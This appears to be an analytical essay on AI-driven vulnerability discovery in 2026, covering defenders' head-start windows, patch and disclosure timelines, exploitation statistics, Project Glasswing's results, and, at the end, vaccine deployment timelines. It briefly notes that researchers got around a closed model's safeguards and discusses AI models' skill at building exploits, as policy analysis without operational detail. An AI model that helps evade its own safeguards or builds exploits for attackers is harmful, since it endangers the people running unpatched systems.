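One warning sign is a large improvement in a model that people already have. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that Z.AI attributes all the gains to further training. So anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June already had the stronger model's base, but would have needed Z.AI's methods and a lot of computing power to reproduce the gains. Toner had warned that new techniques might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

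Large-scale copying of a closed model's answers can also reduce the time defenders have. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. A White House memorandum of April 2026 described unauthorized copies as falling short of the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true and gives the cyber abilities of GLM-5.1 as an example. If so, selling access to a closed model may shorten defenders' time even while its weights stay secure.

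If an attacker steals a model's weights, defenders have no more time to prepare against that attacker. A government that steals a model may keep it to itself, so ordinary criminals could still lack the capability for months. Defenders therefore need separate estimates for different attackers, and the estimate for a well-funded state may be close to zero.

Safeguard failures can also shorten the time defenders have. Attackers who get around a closed model's safeguards, as Amazon researchers did with Fable 5, do not need to wait for an open-weight equivalent. Defenders therefore learn little about this kind of misuse from measuring the gap between closed and open models.

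Defenders can also wrongly assume that a sudden advance at the frontier gives them extra time. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. If open models had stayed four to seven months behind the old trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview between March and June 2027. In September 2026, Fasano and colleagues wrote that similarly capable models had already arrived.

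GLM-5.3 may not have caught up in every respect. The security firm Irregular found that it could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). That was the firm's best result for an openly available model, but it was behind the leading models. The buffer for building individual exploits may therefore have ended while defenders still had some time to prepare for longer, more complex attacks.

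## Closing software flaws: the steps and the delays

Defenders who expect a dangerous capability to spread within four to seven months need to know how much they can repair in that time. Software offers some of the best evidence, because companies and governments have recorded flaws and fixes for decades. A software flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone do things its developer never intended, such as read other people's files. The developer's correction is called a *patch*.

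### From discovery to the last old copy

Several groups have to act in turn, and each can hold up the next.

| Step | Who acts | Common causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers, the developer's staff or attackers | Nobody examines the code closely |
| Confirmation | The finder, then the developer | Vague or mistaken reports |
| Private report | The finder | No clear contact at the developer |
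| Fix | The developer | Testing, and review by partners such as mobile carriers |
| Public notice | The developer or the finder | Waiting for the fix |
| Installation | Owners of the affected computers | Gradual rollouts, restarts, too many other patches |
| Checking for old copies | Owners, and makers of products that contain the code | Incomplete records of what runs where |

Silvanovich (2026) works at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies. In *How to fix a bug in a fix*, she explains that developers who know a problem is urgent can usually confirm it and write a patch quickly. Testing and delivery then take most of the time. A bad update can leave a phone unable to work or even to receive another update, so developers often send a patch to a few users first and watch for trouble. Delivery is also delayed because many devices check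 for updates only at set intervals and people put off restarting their computers.

Some developers can avoid much of this delay by switching off the faulty part of a program remotely. Apple did so in 2019, when it disabled group calls in FaceTime because callers could use a flaw to eavesdrop. Users lose a feature for a while but don't have to install anything. This works only if the developer built and tested the switch beforehand.

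The last step is easy to neglect. Developers build programs partly from components that other people wrote, so one flaw can exist in thousands of products, and each manufacturer has to issue its own update. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record their activity. A US government review board concluded in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

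### Why secrecy has a deadline

Owners need to hear about a patch, and the notice usually includes a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of disclosed software flaws. But attackers read the same notices. They can also compare the new version of a program with the old one, see which code changed, and work out the flaw. Everyone who has not yet installed the patch is then in more danger than before.

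AI has made this comparison much faster. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, now treats no delay between a patch and an attack as "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". The delay that matters is then the *patch gap*, the time between the release of a fix and its installation.

Keeping the flaw secret forever would not solve the problem, because an attacker may already have found it and a developer with no deadline has little reason to hurry. The usual compromise is for the finder to report the flaw privately, give the developer 90 days to fix it, and then publish the details even if no fix exists.

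From 2021, Project Zero gave users another 30 days to install the fix if the developer fixed the flaw in time. In July 2025 it began announcing, within a week of each report, which product the report concerned and when the deadline would expire (Schneier on Security, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, 2025). In November 2026 it dropped the extra 30 days. The deadline itself will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028.

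The main reason, according to Silvanovich, is that AI makes several people more likely to find the same flaw, so secrecy protects users for less time. Developers objected to an immediate cut in the deadline. They warned that it would expose users while companies were still improving their methods, and that staff might fix a flaw with a deadline before a more serious one that had none. They also warned that some companies might decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying.

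The 90-day rule is a small pause that ends whether or not the defense is ready. The deadline is deliberately fixed, because the threat of publication makes the developer work faster. A government could use a fixed deadline in the same way when pausing a capability only if the people it pressures can build the defense. Hospitals and small businesses that depend on other companies' patches could do little to meet such a deadline.

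### WannaCry: a patch that came first

On March 14, 2017, Microsoft published a patch for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted code for attacking the flaw, which Microsoft said came from the US National Security Agency. On May 12, 59 days after the patch, attackers launched WannaCry, a *worm*, or program that copies itself from one computer to another. It locked people's files and demanded payment, and within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

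On March 17 and again on April 28, the technology agency of Britain's National Health Service told hospitals to install the patch. WannaCry still disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, and health officials estimated that hospitals canceled some 19,000 appointments. According to the National Audit Office, which investigated the attack, most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, for which the patch was already available. Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP in 2014 and released a free public patch for it only after the attack had begun.

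The researcher Marcus Hutchins halted most of the spread by luck. He registered a web address he had found in the worm's code, and this turned out to make new copies shut themselves down.

The defense begins when each owner installs the patch. Dating it from the patch's publication would give WannaCry no exposure window. Even installing the patch may not protect a machine. On June 27, 105 days after Microsoft released its patch, a second worm called NotPetya used the same flaw. It also stole passwords from infected machines and used them to enter others on the same network, including patched ones.

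### How soon attackers use a disclosed flaw

Attackers now often need far less than 59 days. The security company Rapid7 found that in the third quarter of 2026, exploitation began an average of three days after public disclosure, and 71% of it began within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The average is probably a median, since a mean of three days is unlikely if 29% took longer than a week.

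Rapid7 says its quarterly reports draw on the networks it monitors for customers and on its own threat research. It tracked 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity, so the three-day figure describes how fast attackers move when they attack a serious flaw and excludes flaws that nobody exploits.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares disclosed flaws with observed attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026 had led to an observed attack. The Google report gives an example of the delay before exploitation rather than an average. One group exploited a flaw in BeyondTrust's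 remote-access software within four days of disclosure, and five more groups did so within a week.

Some attacks exploit a *zero-day* flaw, which the developer doesn't yet know about and so hasn't patched. Google counted an average of 8 of these a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026. The 2026 rate comes to roughly 88 in eight months. If the counts are comparable, well over half of the 141 exploited flaws were zero-days, and even installing patches instantly could not have protected the first victims.

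A third company's data look very different. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports a median of 80 days from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation. VulnCheck included all 495 flaws whose exploitation it first learned of in the first half of 2026, whatever their age. About 11% had been public for more than four years.

The longer delays matter when estimating what patches can achieve. In VulnCheck's data, attackers had exploited 23% of the flaws by the day of publication, too early for patching to help. They exploited another 15% within 31 days. For the remaining 61%, judging by the first evidence of an attack, an owner who installed the patch within a month would have been in time. These shares give every flaw equal weight, but a flaw that attackers use at once against large companies may do far more harm than an old one in a website plug-in.

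Exploitation seems to be getting faster. VulnCheck's median was 120 days in 2025. Rapid7 also measures the time from a flaw's publication to its addition to the KEV list, the US government's list of flaws known to have been used in attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that the median fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025 and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. But this measure depends on how quickly officials update the list, which omits many exploited flaws. Only 12 of the 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use against its decoy computers were on it.

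Three days is a sensible planning figure for a serious flaw in an internet-connected system, though sometimes even that is too long. In October 2026, the first reported attempts to exploit a flaw called PHP2Shell came 19 minutes after its disclosure, according to *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026). Amazon had detected an attempt four days before the disclosure.

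### How long installation takes

Suppose that owners update half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days. The share still open after t days is then

(1/2)^(t/30)

On day 3, when attacks might begin, 93% of machines are vulnerable. On day 60, about when WannaCry struck, 25% are still vulnerable, and on day 90, 12.5% are.

How much harm the patch prevents depends on when attackers strike. The next table compares this pace with one three times as fast, on the assumption that harm is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines.

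| Timing of attacks | Harm prevented if half are updated every 30 days | Harm prevented if half are updated every 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| All on day 3 | 7% | 19% |
| All on day 60 | 75% | 98% |
| Spread evenly over a year | 88% | 96% |

A company can therefore have an excellent patching record by the end of the year but have had almost no protection against an attacker who strikes in the first week. To protect even half the machines by day 3, owners would have to update half of them every three days.

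Real owners patch faster at first than those in this example, but leave more machines unprotected in the end. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi 2026) analyzes over a billion records from customers of the security company Qualys. In 2025, 35% of vulnerable instances were still open 28 days after the US government had listed the flaw as exploited, compared with 52% on day 28 in the example. But about 9% stayed open with no prospect of repair soon. If 9% of machines in the example never got the patch, the harm prevented over a year would fall from 88% to 80%. Qualys also starts counting late, since attackers are already using a flaw when officials list it.

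Patching worsened in 2025. In 2024, 27% of instances were still open on day 28. Verizon, the telecommunications company whose annual report used the Qualys data, found that the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The 13,000 organizations Verizon studied fully fixed only 26% of the KEVs that affected them, down from 38%.

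Abbasi reports a median of nine days from detection to closure, the same as before. That median seems to cover only instances that owners closed, which would leave out every machine that nobody updated. People were working no more slowly, but they had more to do, as the number of instances linked to KEVs rose from 69 million to 527 million in four years. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, Verizon's analysts wrote that "there are often too many vulnerabilities and not enough time". The rise came before AI systems began finding very large numbers of flaws in 2026.

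Because attackers use so few flaws, choosing the right patches can help more than installing all of them a little faster. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off the rest. According to VulnCheck, the deadline can be as short as three days, for example when attackers are already using the flaw. This approach works only as well as officials can predict which flaws attackers will choose.

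Organizations can also limit the damage from a flaw before they know about it. Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec, told a conference in November that organizations should assume attackers will get in. Coker reports that he advised them to let only approved programs run and to give each account no more access than it needs. Symantec sells such defenses, but the advice follows from the numbers, because on day 3 most protection has to come from something other than the patch.

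### Can the flaws run out?

Fast patching protects people from known flaws. Whether software becomes safer in the long run depends on how many unknown flaws remain, and researchers have disagreed about that for two decades.

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla doubted that finding flaws in software meaningfully reduced the number left. He used reports from ICAT, a US government database, to track the discovery of flaws in four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. If each system had a limited stock of flaws, people should have found fewer as it aged, but Rescorla could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

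He concluded that finding and publishing flaws might do more harm than good. Publication helps attackers exploit systems whose owners are slow to install the fix, and attackers might never have discovered the flaw on their own. If a program has 1,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, an attacker who would have found 10 of them loses one on average when defenders fix 100, and nine when they fix 900.

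Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found evidence of a shrinking stock of flaws in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers are unusually careful about security. From the records of changes to the code, they could tell when each flaw was introduced, which Rescorla's database could not reliably show. About 62% of the flaws were already there when the study period began. Reports of these old flaws became significantly rarer over time, but the decline was slow, and it took at least 2.6 years to find half of them.

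The two results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Rescorla found no decline, but his data were rather poor and could have missed one. Ozment and Schechter did find a decline, but only in a single, well-maintained system, and reports may have fallen partly because fewer people were looking for flaws.

Later evidence supports both the idea that old code contains fewer flaws over time and Rescorla's worry that defenders and attackers may find different ones. Google's Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert reported in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) that mistakes in handling a computer's memory fell from 76% of Android's flaws to 24% in about six years, mainly because developers wrote new code in safer programming languages. They left most of the old code as it was. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), however, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the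 research institute RAND studied more than 200 secret exploits and estimated that outsiders discover only 5.7% of the underlying flaws in a year. If so, most fixes would not affect the flaws in an attacker's secret collection.

The number of unknown flaws also depends on how fast developers add new ones. If a program has 1,000 unknown flaws and new code adds 100 a year, defenders who find and fix 10% of them each year only keep the total at 1,000. If they fix 50% a year, it eventually falls to 200. An AI system that finds flaws could make a similar reduction possible, if owners install the patches and developers do not use AI to write faulty code faster.

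If the stock of flaws can shrink this much, releasing a flaw-finding capability is partly reversible. Defenders who get it first can use a pause to fix most of the flaws attackers would have found, and the government can end the pause when repeated searches with the best available system turn up few new serious flaws. If the stock is practically endless, another six months of searching barely raises the share of flaws found, and a pause may need renewing indefinitely.

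AI may change which answer is closer to the truth. Silvanovich expects attackers and defenders to use similar models and find the same flaws more often. If they do, each fix is more likely to take a flaw away from an attacker. But an unpatched flaw also becomes more dangerous, so defenders benefit from this overlap only if they search first and owners install the patches promptly.

### What a patch leaves behind

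A patch keeps new intruders from using the same flaw, but it does not remove those who are already inside. In the BeyondTrust attacks, intruders copied data and installed further malicious programs. Those programs could have stayed on the network if the owner only installed the patch afterwards. Finding them takes a separate investigation, and the owner may never be sure that it caught everything.

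After data are stolen, a company can change passwords and replace payment cards, but it cannot make medical records or private messages secret again. Some stolen data also help attackers find new flaws. In the Brickstorm campaign, according to Computer Weekly, intruders took source code and development documents that they could study for weaknesses in the victims' products. A patch for the first flaw would not fix any others they find this way.

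Other devices never get a patch, because the manufacturer has gone out of business or stopped supporting the model. Some owners can disconnect such a device or put it behind a firewall, which blocks unwanted network traffic. Unsupported equipment at the edge of networks, such as routers and firewalls, is a serious enough problem that CISA issued a directive on it in the first half of 2026. Often the only full repair is to buy a new device, but the owner of a hospital scanner or factory controller may not be able to afford a replacement for many years.

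## What happened when AI found flaws faster than people could fix them

Between April and December 2026, defenders had a chance to fix software flaws before a powerful new way of finding them reached everyone else. Anthropic gave them a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly, and they used it to search some of the world's most important software. The figures since then are good evidence of what a head start can achieve, although nobody can know what would have happened without one.

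### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to the model and up to $100 million in credits for using it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argued that other companies would soon build models with similar skills and that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse, so the people who maintain the most widely used software should start first. OpenAI began a similar program for trusted partners on May 7.

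In effect, this was a conditional pause. Anthropic planned to release models of this class once it had much stronger safeguards, and it released Fable 5 on June 9. The condition concerned only the safeguards, so the pause could end even if many flaws remained unfixed.

By May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own code, and several told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total.

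Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain many of them. For each possible flaw, Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduced the problem, reassessed its severity and checked whether a fix already existed. They then wrote a detailed report for the maintainers, who had to design the patch.

The model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws by May 22 and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of those. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them.

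### Thousands of reports and a few hundred fixes

In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), Oracle engineer Alan Coopersmith recorded the first figures from Anthropic's public dashboard. These showed that by May 22 the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 fixes. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has followed the numbers since, using Anthropic's ledger of its reports. The table combines Coopersmith's figures with those from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

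| Open-source flaws | May 22 | September 8 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the model | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, with no fix recorded | 1,499 | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Duplicate or withdrawn | Not given | 247 | 2,073 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 | 217 |

Maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, so the fix rate of about 0.6% that comes from dividing the 217 fixes by the 37,966 findings is misleading. Of the flaws they had either fixed or still had waiting, maintainers had fixed about 6% in May, 9% in September and 4% in November. The rate fell after September because the number of reports more than doubled in the autumn while the ledger gained only 15 fixes.

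In May, Anthropic could reasonably reply that it was too early to judge, since most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw. By August 20, those 90 days had passed for every flaw reported by May 22, so that explanation no longer applied to them. Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But that average can include only patched flaws, so it can't be used to predict how long the others will stay unpatched.

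People could neither review nor fix flaws as fast as AI found them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Maintainers were already struggling with many poor AI-written reports from other people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

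Anthropic responded with a tool called OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. The company had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. This gets information to them sooner but leaves them more to check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, went through 34 of the reports he received. He rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as low severity, and had nine left to assess.

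### What the counts leave out

The ledger's count of 217 fixes understates Glasswing's total because it covers only the open-source scans and omits the fixes that partners made in their own products. Mozilla alone made 271 fixes in one version of Firefox.

Even the open-source count is probably too low. In September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes while its ledger showed 202, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. By November he had found 442 published CVEs he could attribute to Anthropic. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches. If all 442 CVEs had fixes, maintainers would have fixed roughly 9% of the flaws reported to them, which is more than 4% but still a small share.

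Other errors make the backlog look more dangerous than it is. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3% high or critical. Stenberg's results suggest that some reports need no security fix. VulnCheck has a commercial reason to play down raw counts of discoveries because it sells information about which flaws attackers use, but the maintainers' ratings also suggest that those counts overstate the danger.

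The number of duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waited, the more likely someone else was to find the flaw first. Some duplicates may be repeated entries, but if most are independent discoveries, people using AI are finding many of the same flaws, as Silvanovich expected.

### Whether the model or the money made the difference

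Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview distinguishes finding a flaw from building an attack that exploits it, two skills that news reports often conflated. The model was clearly a large advance at building attacks. Some skeptics had thought it no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, based partly on tests of an early version or on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found an improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages.

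The advance in finding flaws is harder to measure. Twenty-one major software organizations disclosed serious flaws at a rate 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Epoch AI points out that spending on the search also rose, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used as examples. This weakens Anthropic's case but doesn't refute it, because recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

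Curl was a harder test because its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised several false alarms. Stenberg saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. This is encouraging for defenders, because it suggests that even a much better model may find little of importance in a program that people have already searched thoroughly.

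Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered. The model could test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it, which saves reviewers time and is especially useful when they are the bottleneck.

A decision about release needs to consider finding flaws and building attacks separately. Withholding Mythos Preview kept most people from using a model that was much better at building attacks. It could do far less to stop them from finding flaws, since models already on sale were good at that.

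### A record number of disclosed flaws

Glasswing's open-source reports account for very little of the year's total. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs by November 13, and only about 0.5% of the year's CVEs were attributable to Anthropic. Another count stood just below 98,000 the next morning. There were about 48,000 in all of 2025.

Even halfway through 2026, forecasters underestimated how many CVEs the year would bring. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes a July forecast of about 66,000 for the year, 46% above the original forecast. According to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), the total passed that figure in September and reached 106,057 by the end of November.

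Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. Changes in record-keeping explain part of it. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, notes that more organizations can now issue CVE numbers. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, gained that right in 2024 and soon gave numbers to thousands of ordinary bug fixes. Those extra entries also raised the totals for 2024 and 2025, so they cannot account for the sudden rise in 2026. Epoch AI (2026) also found a surge when it counted only serious flaws disclosed by the 21 major organizations. The July count was about 2,500, roughly five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

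Microsoft's monthly security updates give an idea of how much work this created for the people installing patches. In *There's only so much code*, Dontje (2026) reports that Microsoft published about 100 advisories a month before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Dontje works for Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco. Talos has had to assign more staff to keep up. In its view, large companies can cope for now, but open-source projects are being overwhelmed.

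### Outages from hurried repairs

According to *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026), Microsoft's Outlook email failed for users in more than 70 countries on Thursday, November 12. The next day, US aviation authorities halted flights in the longest nationwide stop since September 11, 2001. By the following Tuesday, several large banks, United Airlines, Apple and a classified National Security Agency network had had problems too.

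Many people suspected that an attack had caused the outages. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the country was "not under systemic attack" and that companies' patching was sometimes causing short-term disruption (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*). Experts quoted in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) agreed, and warned that rushed patches can fail because they change core systems. Banks and the NSA reportedly blamed the outages on hurried fixes to flaws that AI had found (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*).

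The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence that it accounts for any particular outage. The operators mentioned a network upgrade, a router and a software release, any of which could have failed in an ordinary month. Some of these changes may have included a security fix.

Still, the earlier calculations left out the harm from outages like these. Suppose patches prevent 80 of every 100 units of harm from attacks, but installing them in a hurry causes outages that do 10 units of harm. The net coverage is then 0.7 instead of 0.8. In the two-period example, release at coverage of 0.8 does exactly as much good as harm on average, so at 0.7 release would be worse than a ban. Testing each patch for longer would reduce the outages but leave systems open to attack for longer.

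### Exploitation has risen more slowly than disclosure

In 2026, attackers did not exploit new flaws as fast as researchers disclosed them. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026), also from Talos, compares the first nine months of the year with the same months of 2025. The number of CVEs rose 105%, but additions to the KEV list rose only 37%, after a rise of 30% the year before. By the time Dontje wrote in October, attackers had exploited only three of Microsoft's 975 September flaws.

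Later figures are less reassuring. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), a small firm's tally of the government list, found 324 additions by November 27, up 45% from 224 a year earlier. Most of the increase came after July. The next table shows the firm's monthly figures alongside Epoch AI's monthly CVE counts.

| Period | CVEs in 2025 | CVEs in 2026 | KEVs added in 2025 | KEVs added in 2026 |
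|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 27,315 | 44,659 | 152 | 172 |
| August to November | 15,054 | 61,398 | 72 | 152 |

From August on, disclosed flaws quadrupled compared with the year before and known exploited flaws (KEV) doubled, though the KEV figures stop on November 27. Autumn 2025 was quiet, which exaggerates the change, but daily KEV additions also rose by more than half between the first seven months of 2026 and the months since. That rise came at about the time Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, but also when disclosures surged, so it is unclear from the timing whether attackers were using better models or had more published flaws to choose from.

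VulnCheck, which has a longer list of exploited flaws than the government does, finds that the share of CVEs that are exploited has held steady at about 1.4%, according to KIberblick. Because the number of CVEs has doubled, a steady share would mean that the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too. Zero Day Clock advises against dividing one count by the other, because changes in who may issue CVE numbers affect only the number of disclosures.

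Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's analysts attribute this year's rise mainly to attackers' rapid use of high-risk exploits, not to a flood of new zero-days. The analysts think attackers may find it easier to have AI study a published patch than to search for an unknown flaw. If so, every patch from a program like Glasswing also gives attackers something to study.

Some signs suggest that the worst has not happened. KBY found that 28 of this year's KEV additions had a known link to ransomware, compared with 29 in the same period of 2025. Rosendahl found that 29% of the exploited flaws from 2026 were added to the list on the day they were disclosed, only slightly more than in 2025. A third of all the additions were flaws from 2025 or earlier, so attackers were still exploiting many flaws that owners could have patched long ago.

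The PHP2Shell flaw of October shows how hard it is to judge such a scare as it happens. Researchers recorded more than 50,000 attempts to exploit it by October 26, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no widespread success. Two days later, *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* (Arghire, 2026) reported that hackers had used it to break into systems at an organization affiliated with the US government. By late November, one firewall manufacturer had reported attacks in which hackers went on to wipe its customers' servers.

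Firewalls were exposed because they contained the faulty component, just as many products contained Log4j. In the month to November 19, network equipment makers issued 38 advisories for flaws on the KEV list, 33 of them about components that someone else had written, according to ThreatRoundup's *Your Firewall’s Worst Bugs Aren’t Even Its Vendor’s Code* (2026).

The rate of exploitation is also low partly because many of the CVEs are recent. About 46% of those published by the end of November had come out in the previous three months, and VulnCheck's median delay before exploitation was 80 days, so many attacks using these newer CVEs may not have happened yet or come to light.

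### Signs of a peak

Talos thinks the number of newly found flaws may eventually fall. Dontje argues that AI is working through decades of neglected problems in old, widely used code. In the past, discoveries rose sharply when researchers learned to look for a new type of flaw, then declined as fewer were left to find. If developers also check new code with AI before releasing it, fewer flaws will replace the old ones. Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of the Linux kernel, also sees signs of a peak.

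The monthly figures give this some support. CVEs rose 22% in September, 14% in October and only 1% in November. The number rated high or critical fell 6% in November, from 8,492 to 7,995. Microsoft's count also fell, from 1,415 to a little over 1,200.

One month is too little to establish a peak, though. CVEs without a severity rating rose by 627 in November, more than serious ones fell, so later ratings could erase the decline. Disclosures in the first days of December continued at about November's pace. Even if disclosures did peak, maintainers and reviewers might simply have reached their limit, since a flaw only gets a CVE once someone has had time to confirm it.

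A falling number of CVEs would therefore be a poor signal for ending a pause. Repeated searches that find few flaws, as in curl, would be a better one.

### What the head start was worth

Defenders did best where one organization could find a flaw, write the patch and deliver it, as Mozilla could for Firefox. Owning the code seems to have mattered more than which model found the flaw. Businesses using Claude Security, which is based on the weaker, publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference from its open-source results mostly to these businesses fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually have to go through volunteers.

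For open-source software, a longer pause on its own would have achieved little. Maintainers had 4,866 reports waiting on November 2, and the ledger had gained 15 fixes in the previous eight weeks. At that rate, clearing the reports would take almost 49 years. If the true rate were ten times as high, it would take nearly five years, or about two and a half if half the reports needed no fix. Open models took about four months to match Mythos Preview's ability to build complete exploits.

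Paying for more maintainers and reviewers would shorten that wait, whereas giving the same volunteers a better tool for finding flaws would lengthen it. A government that imposes a pause so that defenders can catch up should therefore budget for repairs from the first day. It should decide when to end the pause by the share of important systems running the fixes, not by the number of flaws found or patches written.

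The head start may have prevented mass exploitation, but other explanations fit the same figures. Attackers may not have needed new flaws while so many old ones remained open. They may also have lacked the people to run more attacks at once, a limit that AI agents could remove. Glasswing probably prevented some attacks on products like Firefox, whose makers found and fixed hundreds of flaws within weeks. It must have done much less to protect open-source software, where thousands of flaws still had no fix when similar models reached the public.

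## Vaccines, drugs and other protection against a released pathogen

Vaccines take much longer to deploy than a software patch, which a company can send to millions of computers within hours. Developers have to test vaccines on people, factories have to fill the vials, and health workers have to give the injections. A pathogen also spreads by itself, so the harm grows in the meantime.

A vaccine protects people from one pathogen and perhaps its close relatives, much as a software patch fixes a single flaw. It doesn't remove the capability to create or alter pathogens, so someone who still has that capability could release a different one.

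### From the first cases to the first doses

COVID-19 provides the best record of how long each step takes. The first known patients fell ill in December 2019, and it took several weeks to notice the outbreak. On January 3, 2020, Yong-Zhen Zhang's laboratory in Shanghai received a sample from one patient, and within two days it had read the virus's full genetic sequence. The team published the sequence on January 11.

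Vaccine developers could start as soon as they had the sequence. The dates below come mainly from *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. The last two rows use figures from *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022).

| Step | Date | Days since publication of the sequence |
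|---|---|---|
| Moderna produces its first batch | Late February 2020 | 42 |
| Moderna starts its first trial in people | March 16, 2020 | 65 |
| Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech start their largest trials | July 27, 2020 | 198 |
| Britain authorizes the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | December 2, 2020 | 326 |
| A patient receives the first dose outside a trial | December 8, 2020 | 332 |
| 45.5% of the world's population has had two doses | December 8, 2021 | 697 |

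Trials and review took 223 of the 326 days before authorization, counting from April 23, when Pfizer and BioNTech gave their vaccine to the first volunteer. The largest trials, which compare how often vaccinated and unvaccinated people fall ill, still took only about four months instead of the usual 26 to 48. CEPI estimates that companies also cut the waiting between steps from roughly a year to less than three weeks. AstraZeneca began commercial production during testing, at the risk of having to throw the doses away.

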